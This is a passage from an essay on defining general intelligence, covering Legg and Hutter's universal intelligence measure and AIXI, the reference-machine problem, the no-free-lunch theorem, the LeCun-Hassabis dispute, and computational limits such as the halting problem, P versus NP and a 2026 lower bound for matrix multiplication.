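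There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests also rely on this principle. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58.

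Their yardstick for simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce them. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, one of 5 bits has 1/32, and one of 20 bits has less than a millionth. All the weights together add up to no more than 1. (Because they are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns plain averages over all problems, does not apply.)

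Deep Blue does badly on this measure. Its reward from chess is high, but chess carries little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it makes some progress in a huge number of environments. Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would do. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they suggest that people may not score so highly compared with some learning programs. Legg and Veness mention a small experiment by another group, using much simpler environments, in which people did no better than a basic learning program.

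### AIXI

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined several years earlier, gets the highest possible score by design, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from the theory behind it.

At the start, AIXI treats every computable environment as possible and the simpler ones as more probable. It adjusts these probabilities with each observation. Before each action, it considers every possible future in every environment that is still possible, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. In the coin game, the initial possibilities would include fair coins, biased coins, coins that follow some pattern and infinitely many stranger ones. After a long run of double heads, the environments that predict double heads would have most of the probability, and AIXI would guess two.

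Even AIXI, the most intelligent agent in the theory, scores less than 1, because some computable environments give no reward whatever the agent does. AIXI is therefore not all-powerful, even though the theory gives it unlimited computing power.

No computer can run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. To prove that a 1,000-bit program is the shortest one for some object, we would have to show that no shorter program produces it. Running all the shorter programs can't always settle this, because some may never stop, and no program can always tell which ones. Even if somebody supplied the complexities AIXI needs for its starting probabilities, working through every possible future would take far too long.

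An uncomputable definition can still be useful. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no pattern that would allow a much shorter description, though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. In practice, people run a batch of tests, knowing they may miss a pattern. Legg and Hutter see their measure the same way, as an ideal that practical tests can approximate.

### The choice of reference machine

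A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs it, just as it depends on the language in everyday programming. Legg and Veness explain that a machine resembling Lisp, a language that specialises in lists, would give short programs, and so high weights, to environments that lists describe well. A machine resembling Prolog, whose programs are largely logical rules, would favour environments with a logical structure.

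The choice of universal computer can greatly change the weights in the intelligence measure, though it hardly matters for many other purposes. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translator program, so changing the computer changes an object's complexity by at most the length of the translator. A 100-bit difference is trivial for an object with a complexity of a million bits. But the intelligence measure uses complexity as an exponent, so the same difference multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 2^100, or about 10^30.

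A far smaller difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose agents A and B do equally well in every environment except P and Q. A's expected reward is 0.8 in P and 0.2 in Q, while B's is 0.4 in P and 0.9 in Q. On one reference machine, P has a complexity of 3 bits and Q has a complexity of 5 bits, while on another, P has 5 and Q has 3.

| Reference machine | Weight of P | Weight of Q | A's score from P and Q | B's score from P and Q |
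|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| Second | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.050 | 0.125 |

A is more intelligent according to the first machine and B according to the second, though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how extreme the changes can be, using a version of the measure that differs in technical details. One of their constructions uses an environment that never rewards an agent whose first action is the same as AIXI's ("hell"), but gives any other agent the maximum reward forever ("heaven"). If the reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

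In this example AIXI uses one machine and the scorer uses another. An AIXI that used the scorer's machine would still get the highest score, but it might not do anything that people would call intelligent. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that makes AIXI expect no reward ever again once it departs from the policy. AIXI will then follow the policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. It never learns that its expectation is wrong, because it would have to depart from the policy to find out. If the policy is bad enough, this AIXI's score on a different, fixed machine comes arbitrarily close to the minimum. But if the scorer adopts the machine constructed for the policy, following that policy scores almost as high as possible, even if it means doing nothing.

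Another of their theorems shows that no agent can beat another in every computable environment, as system C beat the other systems on every task in the earlier table. If two agents ever behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second from that point on, and another does the reverse. A machine can therefore outdo people at every task only if the tasks exclude environments designed to punish it.

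### The weight of simple environments

People who agreed on a machine might still object to the weights. Samuel Alexander, an analyst at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the simpler ones. The 100-bit figure is best taken as an illustration, since the real cut-off depends on the machine. The general point holds because the weights have a finite total, so some finite list of environments must carry at least 99% of it, leaving at most 1% for the infinitely many others. A realistic simulation of running a hospital would presumably need a very long program and so have a tiny weight. Two agents could therefore differ enormously at work that people care about and still get almost the same score.

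Alexander's alternative compares two agents by a kind of election, in which each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward there, regardless of the margin. A mathematical object called an ultrafilter determines which sets of environments are enough to win. Different ultrafilters can give different winners. Some let a single environment decide every election, and logicians have proved that nobody can write down an explicit example of the other kind. Alexander thinks a definition should leave such arbitrary choices open as a parameter rather than build them in. Doing so is more candid than picking one machine and calling the result universal, but it doesn't settle which choice to make.

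### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Like Legg and Hutter's formula, the definition in Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) depends on a choice of tasks. Majumdar defines an AGI as an agent that meets nine requirements, including breadth, robustness and the ability to transfer learning between tasks. Whether an agent meets them depends on the family of tasks, the probability of each task, how performance is scored, and the agent's budget of time, memory and other resources. Majumdar argues that "AGI" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies all of these.

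This basic point is right, at least for requirements such as breadth, under which an agent must succeed at a randomly chosen task with at least a certain probability. An agent that is good at chess and bad at poker will pass if nearly all the tasks are chess and fail if nearly all are poker.

The proofs do not support the paper's stronger claims. The paper claims that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities of tasks can stop an agent from qualifying as AGI, but the proof needs a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 10% of tasks and an agent fails on 2%, the agent still meets the breadth requirement after any shift of up to eight percentage points. An agent that does well at each task, like system C, will meet a standard of expected performance however often each task comes up, contrary to Majumdar's conclusion that no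 such standard can hold for every distribution of tasks. The proof that universal robustness is impossible uses the inequality 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is false whenever the allowed failure rate, δ, is above zero.

Majumdar also claims that no AI can reliably verify that it, or a successor it has designed, is an AGI, which would undermine some accounts of self-improving machines. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, according to which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. But the theorem doesn't cover Majumdar's agents, because they have fixed limits on time and memory. Checking a successor may well be very hard, but this argument doesn't show that it is impossible. Majumdar dismisses forecasts of when AGI will arrive as category errors, but forecasters can avoid this charge by saying which tasks they mean.

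### The search for a natural machine

One could object that Leike and Hutter's machines are contrived, since nobody would choose one with a threat of hell built into it. Legg and Hutter had already suggested restricting the choice to simple machines, and expected that switching between these would have little effect on the ranking of highly intelligent agents.

Legg and Veness tried out one simple machine. They took a tiny programming language with eight commands, added a ninth for randomness, and used randomly generated programs as environments, 10,000 of them in most tests. Short programs came up more often, so the sampling itself gave them more weight. Programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond were discarded. In long runs the agents ranked as expected. One that acted at random scored zero, more sophisticated learning programs did progressively better, and an approximation to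 AIXI came first. The approximation learned slowly, though, and its place in the ranking changed in shorter runs. The results stayed broadly the same when Legg and Veness made minor changes to the machine, such as using more symbols. This is encouraging, but they describe it as one data point, and small variations on a single machine are weak evidence of how agents would score on a very different one.

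Theorists have also looked for a principled way to exclude the bad machines. One idea is to require short translators to and from some standard machine, but this may exclude fewer bad machines than hoped. If Leike and Hutter want AIXI to obey whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, their machine with the threat needs only about 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

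In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine. His idea, roughly, was to hop at random from one machine to another, with a hop more likely when the translator between the two is short, and to count a machine as natural if the hops often lead to it in the long run. The attempt failed because no stable long-run frequencies exist.

Another option is to change the agent. A version of AIXI with an added drive to explore would eventually disobey the threat and discover that it was empty. With any reference machine, such an agent ends up doing nearly as well as it can from the situation its exploring has led to. That situation may be a trap with very low rewards, and Leike and Hutter warn that the agent must try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Better exploration also doesn't settle which reference machine the scorer should use.

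Legg and Veness mention a more practical option, a complex reference machine modelled on the real world, so that the test would favour the environments an agent is most likely to meet in real life. Anyone who wants a useful AI might sensibly choose such a machine, but they would have to rely on their own knowledge and goals, because no theorem determines the choice. Each reference machine gives a precise mathematical definition of general intelligence and an ideal agent that maximises it, but which machine to use depends on the problems people expect, or want, the agent to face.

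## Can any learner be general? The no-free-lunch theorem and the LeCun–Hassabis dispute

Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. If every possible problem counts equally instead, all learners do equally well on average. The physicist David Wolpert proved this no-free-lunch theorem in 1996, and critics of AGI often cite it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) that for yes-or-no questions, every learner's accuracy on cases it hasn't seen averages 50% across all possible problems.

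### A proof with eight cases

Suppose an input consists of three bits, each 0 or 1. There are eight possible inputs, and an unknown rule labels each one 0 or 1. A learner sees that 000, 001, 010 and 100 have the label 0, while 011 and 101 have the label 1. It must guess the labels of the other two inputs, 110 and 111.

The last two inputs can be labeled in four ways, and there is a fairly natural rule for each. Most people would guess that the label is 1 whenever at least two of the bits are 1.

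| Rule that fits the six known labels | Label of 110 | Label of 111 | Correct guesses if the learner answers 1 and 1 | Correct guesses if the learner answers 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two bits are 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Exactly two bits are 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The last bit is 1 and so is at least one other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The last bit is 1 and so is exactly one other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
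| Average | | | 1 | 1 |

Both learners average one right out of two, the same as tossing a coin. No other method can do better, because two of the four rules give each unseen input a 1 and two give it a 0, so any guess is right half the time. The six known labels eliminate many rules but don't help predict the other two labels.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general case by the same kind of counting. With n inputs, k possible labels and m labels already known, k^(n−m) rules fit the data, and k^(n−m−1) of them give a given label to a given unseen input. In the example, these counts are 4 and 2.

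A learner can therefore beat chance only if it favours some of the rules that fit the data over others, and only on problems where the rules it favours tend to be right. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias. Experience alone can't supply the bias, even if rules like "at least two" have worked before. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that learning which rules tend to work is itself a learning problem, so the theorem applies to it too.

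They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature has a fixed, inborn rule that turns any number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. Every day the creatures face one number, and only those that answer with the same number survive. If the original population contained every possible rule in equal proportions, only one in 19 of the creatures that answered correctly for three days will survive the fourth, which is no better than chance. If simple rules such as "repeat the number" were more common at the start, many more will survive. Selection can only strengthen a bias that was already there.

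Majumdar uses the theorem to argue that general learning, too, depends on the choice of tasks. This dependence is not a special problem for AGI. When all problems are weighted equally, a mathematician, an earthworm and a coin flip get the same average score, so the average can't be used to rank them by generality. The theorem rules out a machine that learns better than chance across all possible rules, which AGI researchers have never tried to build.

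### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued about this in public. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He objected that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search through the possible moves.

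Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must in practice specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it is learning. But he argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. He conceded that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, may not play perfectly, but found it more remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

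Hassabis has the better of the argument about chess, since playing it badly counts against people's skill but not against their generality.

His claim about Turing machines is too strong, though. With unlimited paper and patience, a person could carry out any computer program by hand, and in that sense the brain is a universal computer. But following a program is much easier than discovering it from examples. No computer program can learn to predict every computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data. If a program reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and always predicts the next digit, we can construct a sequence by running the program and writing down the opposite of each prediction. This sequence is computable because the program is, but the program gets every digit wrong. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963.

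Such a sequence is contrived, and producing it takes slightly more computation than the predictor uses. A learner can still be very broad, but no program can literally learn "anything computable".

The word "approximate" also matters. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input and fail at some simple recursive problems. Writing out their reasoning step by step helps, but they can still process only a finite amount of text at once. That alone needn't disqualify them, since laptops have finite memory too.

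### Counting what a brain can represent

LeCun answered Hassabis on 22 December 2025 with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, the eye sends the brain a string of a million bits. A visual task such as spotting a cat amounts to answering yes or no for every possible string. There are 2^1,000,000 strings, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) different tasks. (The same formula gives 2^(2^3), or 256, for the three-bit inputs above.)

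LeCun then put an upper limit on how many of these tasks a brain could represent. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its neurons. At 32 bits per synapse, describing them all takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so a brain can have at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different settings and can't represent more functions than that. The number of possible tasks is far larger, since its exponent has 301,030 digits and the brain's has 16.

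LeCun had made much the same argument, without the figure for the brain, in a 2019 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, concluding that "we are ridiculously specialized". When Fridman objected that the brain seems impressively good at adjusting to new things, LeCun said that people feel general only because they can't imagine the tasks they are missing. He compared this to a container of gas. We know its pressure, volume and temperature but almost nothing about how each molecule moves, and we call what we don't know "heat". There could be strong patterns in those movements that our brains are not built to notice.

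LeCun's calculation is right, but it applies to every physical machine. A yes-or-no function with no pattern can be stored only as a list of answers, one for each possible input, which here takes 2^1,000,000 bits. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe stored one bit, the whole universe could represent at most 2^(10^80) functions. Since 10^80 is far smaller than 2^1,000,000, the universe would also be ridiculously specialised by LeCun's standard. This is a good reason to reject the idea of a machine that can do literally anything, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could be more general than a person, or whether people are more general than cats.

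The functions left out also matter little. Nearly all of them have no description much shorter than the full list of answers, so nobody could write down what the task was. Some of the exceptions may be both useful and invisible to us, as LeCun could reply, but the calculation gives no reason to think so.

LeCun's other argument in the 2019 interview is more convincing. He imagined a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that scrambles the fibres, always in the same way. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun was sure that the child would never see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and the scrambling would send neighbouring points in the scene to distant parts of the cortex. This kind of specialisation matters because a different learner might cope, by noticing which fibres tend to be active together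 and working out from this which ones belong side by side.

### Why real problems are easier than average ones

The no-free-lunch theorem treats all possible problems as equally likely, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that this assumption makes the theorem almost irrelevant in practice. Nearly all possible datasets are random noise. Fewer than one in 500 bit strings has a description even 10 bits shorter than the string itself, and fewer than one in 10^29 has one 100 bits shorter. The theorem therefore averages mostly over problems in which there is nothing to learn.

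In their version of the theorem, if the labels in a dataset are random, a model can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them. The total number of bits it saves in encoding the labels therefore can't be much greater than its size. Given a billion random yes-or-no labels, a model whose shortest description takes a million bits could save at most about a thousandth of a bit per label, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

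Unlike random data, real data usually contain patterns that a model can use to compress them. Sending someone the labels of 50,000 pictures sorted at random into ten equally common classes takes about 166,000 bits. If a model can predict the labels, sending the model and corrections for its mistakes takes fewer bits. Goldblum and colleagues tested this on standard sets of pictures and on tables of data on various subjects. In most cases the total was far below the size for random labels, even when they counted the model and the program needed to decode it. These datasets are a reasonable sample of what people want machines to learn, though not of everything in the universe, because people tend to collect data where they expect to find patterns.

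Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether neural networks have a bias that suits many kinds of data. Convolutional networks, which LeCun helped to invent, treat neighbouring points as related, as the visual cortex does. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, as with LeCun's scrambled optic nerve, but the networks still made good predictions on new rows. A mathematical guarantee based only on how simple the trained networks were came close to predicting their actual error rates. This doesn't contradict LeCun, who claimed that scrambling makes vision worse, not that it makes learning impossible, but it does show that a learner can be useful well outside the domain it was designed for.

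Language models also prefer simple patterns. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas; for example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than the smallest did. GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so the researchers also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random settings. Across 100,000 sequences of 100 digits, even these models produced simpler sequences on average than coin tossing would. This test measured simplicity crudely, only by how soon a sequence began to repeat itself, but the preference clearly wasn't learned.

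Goldblum and colleagues argue that a program can choose a suitable method for each problem, although people often take the theorem to mean that an expert must do so. Suppose a program tries 100 million models on 20,000 test cases and keeps the best. One of so many might do well by luck, but they calculate that, with more than 99% probability, the chosen model's error rate on new cases of the same kind will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error rate. (Their formula in fact gives about 2.4 points.) They also combined a small image-recognition network, which does better with few training pictures, with a large one that does better with many. The combination was set to prefer the small network unless the data favoured the large one, and it did well in both situations.

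Other researchers have studied cases between complete order and complete randomness. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) contains a version of the theorem for cases in which some inputs are much more common than others. The amount of training data a learner needs then depends roughly on the number of common inputs, not the number of possible ones. If only a thousand of a million possible inputs ever occur, the learner needs roughly as much data as it would if those thousand were the only ones possible.

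None of this explains why the world should go on being simple. The evidence that real data are compressible comes from the past, and Ebtekar and colleagues have shown that past success can't justify a bias without assuming another one. What counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe things, which is the problem of the reference machine. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest favouring whatever has a short description given the information a learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, for example, but a computer with internet access can fetch it with a brief command. They prove that no method can do better than an ideal learner of this kind except to the extent that it already contains information about the answers. The ideal learner is uncomputable, like AIXI, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the future will resemble the past. But this is the problem of induction, which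 applies as much to the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow as to AGI.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026), LeCun and three co-authors propose replacing the concept of AGI. They argue that a useful definition must set a goal that is feasible, at least in theory, be consistent, so that anything it calls general really is general, and provide a clear way to measure progress. They think every well-known definition fails.

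| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Test it fails | Reason according to Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| As versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult | Consistency | Human thinking isn't general |
| Hassabis: able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can | Consistency | It covers only human tasks, and only cognitive ones |
| François Chollet (2019): efficiency at acquiring new skills | Consistency | Chollet admits that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense |
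| Morris and colleagues: broad ability at human level or above | Feasibility | Nothing with finite resources could perform so many tasks directly |
| Legg and Hutter: ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Feasibility | Nothing with finite resources could do well in all computable environments |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Assessability | The list of tasks to test would keep growing |

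The consistency test depends on taking "general" to mean "covering everything", but people rarely use the word that way. A general hospital, for example, sends some patients elsewhere. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing about a word, and reply that words matter a great deal when they name the goal of a field. That is a fair reason to choose a better name, but it doesn't make Hassabis's definition inconsistent, since he says which tasks he means.

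The feasibility test matters more to their argument, and here they rely on the no-free-lunch theorem. They argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks will have almost none left for each. This would be true if every task needed separate effort, but learning to read helps a person with thousands of tasks at once, and the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that real problems share a good deal of structure. Their verdict on Legg and Hutter is also odd, because the formula measures intelligence, and an agent's low score doesn't make the measure infeasible.

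Goldfeder and colleagues also reply to Hassabis that, even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle very few of the problems that could exist. In their view, people seem general to themselves only because they can't see what they are missing. This argument repeats LeCun's counting argument and has the same weakness.

Their replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They propose to measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. The emphasis on learning is sensible because, as they say, nobody can test every skill separately, and a system that learns fast will be useful for jobs nobody foresaw.

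However, SAI doesn't clearly pass Goldfeder and colleagues' own tests. They admit they have not defined which tasks count as useful. Measuring speed of learning across many tasks also raises the problem of how to weight them again. And to confirm that a system can learn to beat people at any human task, testers would have to work through an ever-growing list of tasks, which is the same objection they raise to OpenAI's charter.

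SAI is also more ambitious than most definitions of AGI. A machine as capable as an ordinary adult could satisfy Hassabis's definition but not SAI's, which requires the ability to surpass people at everything they do. SAI differs from Bostrom's superintelligence mainly in that it only has to be able to learn superhuman skills, not have them already. Bostrom also requires the machine to vastly outperform the best people, while Goldfeder and colleagues don't say how far SAI must surpass people, or which people. If SAI learned quickly and remembered what it learned, enough training would make it very like a superintelligence. SAI goes further than superintelligence in one way, because it includes useful tasks that no human can do.

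Goldfeder and colleagues might object that they want many specialists rather than one generalist. They argue that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. They note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on a single problem, and that training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at each. With limited resources, a specialist may remain the best choice for a particular job. But their definition describes a single system that can adapt to any human task, and copies of it could each learn a different task. Whether the copies counted as a superintelligence would depend on how closely they worked together, since Bostrom excluded corporations for being too loosely integrated.

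LeCun has said that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", according to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*. Another remark there describes the sensible version of his position as a purely terminological complaint about "AGI". That seems right about whether such machines are possible. LeCun and Hassabis disagree about how to build them, since LeCun doubts that language models will be enough, but neither the no-free-lunch theorem nor the count of possible functions can settle that disagreement.

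## Limits on what any machine could do

LeCun's count of functions shows that no machine can do everything, but nearly all the tasks it rules out are patternless ones that nobody would want done. Other limits rule out things that a person or a machine might badly want. Some come from logic and mathematics and would hold in any universe, while others come from physics. These limits make a strictly all-powerful machine impossible. If "all-powerful" only means able to prevail over humanity, much depends on how close people already are to the limits.

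### The stone and the lost key

In the paradox of the stone, an all-powerful being either cannot make a stone too heavy for it to lift, or can make one but then cannot lift it. The usual solution goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who limited omnipotence to whatever involves no contradiction. In 1963 the philosopher George Mavrodes argued that "a stone too heavy for an omnipotent being to lift" contradicts itself, so there is no such thing to make.

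This repair to the definition of omnipotence is harder to state than it looks. A maker can build something too heavy for itself to lift, as shipbuilders do, and the contradiction appears only when the maker is omnipotent. If omnipotence meant only being able to do whatever is logically possible for oneself, some very limited beings would qualify. Alvin Plantinga imagined a man who by nature can do nothing except scratch his ear. He can do everything that is possible for him, but he is plainly not omnipotent.

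Any machine that can toss coins and erase its records can set itself a task at which it is bound to fail. Suppose it takes a message of a million bits, flips each bit or leaves it alone according to a coin toss, and then destroys every record of the tosses. Any million-bit message could have produced the scrambled text, so the text can't be used to tell which one was the original. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that this cipher is perfectly secure. Nobody, including the machine that scrambled the message, can recover it from the scrambled text alone.

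There could not be two all-powerful machines. If one wanted a lamp on at noon and the other wanted it off, at least one would fail to get its way. This holds even if they never disagree, because the possibility of disagreement is enough to show that at least one of them lacks the power to get its way.

In 1973 the philosopher Peter Geach distinguished between being omnipotent, or able to do everything, and being almighty, or having power over all things. The relative reading is a weaker version of almightiness, in which the machine has power over humanity rather than over all things. The paradox of the stone doesn't refute this reading, because a machine could rule the world and still be unable to open a file it had locked.

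### Programs that no program can predict

The halting problem is the task of telling, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The proof that no program can solve it is short. Suppose a program called Oracle always got the answer right. Given the text of any program and an input for it, Oracle prints either "stops" or "runs for ever". A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses Oracle to find out what that program would do if given its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite. If Oracle prints "stops", Contrary loops for ever, and if Oracle prints "runs for ever", Contrary stops.

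When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops for ever if Oracle prints "stops", and stops if Oracle prints "runs for ever". Oracle is wrong in both cases, so nobody can write a program that always predicts correctly whether a given program will stop.

The proof doesn't depend on how Oracle works, so a superintelligence would do no better than a student. But it only rules out a method that works for every program, and a clever enough argument can still settle individual cases. In 2016 Aaronson and his student Adam Yedidia described a program that would stop if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, was false. For years nobody could say whether it would stop. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the hypothesis made with the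 company's Claude model, which means that the program will never stop. A more intelligent machine could go on settling such cases indefinitely, but there would always be more that it couldn't settle.

The limit is slightly different for real computers because their memory is fixed. A program running on one must either stop or return to a state it has been in before, so in principle we can find out whether it will stop by waiting. But 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2^137,000,000,000 possible states, so the wait could be absurdly long.

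### Problems that take too long

Time becomes a limit well before problems get that large. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in which Facebook's owner asks an employee to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy because it contains only 44,850 pairs of people. But three billion users can form more than 10^2,200 groups of that size, and nobody knows a way to find a suitable one that is significantly faster than trying them all.

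Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. They call the class of such problems P. Another class, NP, contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Whether P and NP are the same is the most famous open question in the field. A fast method for the Facebook problem, for finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, or for any one of tens of thousands of other problems would give a fast method for them all.

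Most experts believe that P and NP differ, which would make all these problems intractable. Recent events are a reason not to treat such beliefs as certain. Until October 2026 many researchers also relied on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks for a setting of n switches that meets a list of conditions. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts. The hypothesis was that, in the worst case, the time any method needs grows exponentially with n. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) states it for logical puzzles of this general kind.

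OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis within about a day of each other. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a method, found by an internal Claude model, whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. Aaronson cut his confidence from 97% to 95% in the conjecture that P and NP differ. He raised it to 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), because the two companies had just proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

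The refutation made no practical difference to solving puzzles. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculates that OpenAI's version still searches exhaustively on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a limit far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 2^266.

Fortnow makes the same point about P and NP. They could be equal because of an algorithm too slow ever to use, or they could differ while ordinary programs work well on the cases people care about. A delivery company can also do without the shortest possible route if it can find a fairly short one. But Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is as hard as solving anything in NP.

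A few natural problems have been proven intractable. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in a version of chess on an n-by-n board takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of n. But winning at chess doesn't require perfect play, and existing programs beat every human without coming close to solving the game.

### A proved minimum for matrix multiplication

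Proving that a task is hard means ruling out every fast method, including those nobody has thought of, while a single fast method is enough to show that it is easy. Mathematicians have proved hardness for surprisingly few everyday tasks. An AI-generated proof from November 2026 did so for matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing time of AI systems.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices calculates each of the n² entries in the result from one row and one column, using n multiplications, so it needs n³ in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can each be split into four blocks and multiplied the same way, so doubling the width multiplies the work by only seven, and the number of multiplications grows as n^2.81.

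Researchers spent decades lowering the exponent. It cannot go below 2, since any method has to produce n² entries, and many people expected the true value to be 2. The comparison below uses matrices with 10,000 rows and columns and ignores constant factors, which can be very large for the newer methods.

| Method or limit | Exponent | n^exponent for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method | 3 | 1 trillion |
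| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| The floor many expected to reach | 2 | 100 million |

On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication cannot be lower than 2.25. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. When n is 10,000, that is 500 million, and no human or machine will ever find an arithmetic method that needs fewer.

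The proof starts by supposing that some method beats 2.25. Anyone with that method could repeatedly shrink certain networks of simple parts that test whether the words in a list are all different. But a separate result sets a minimum size for these networks, and enough rounds of shrinking would take them below it, so the method can't exist.

Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected a bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. William Gasarch, who shares a blog with Fortnow, had thought that 2.25 might be the best possible, but it hadn't occurred to him that anyone would prove it. He also notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that the result covers only methods built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A method that manipulates the individual bits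 of the numbers might conceivably be faster, although he doubts it.

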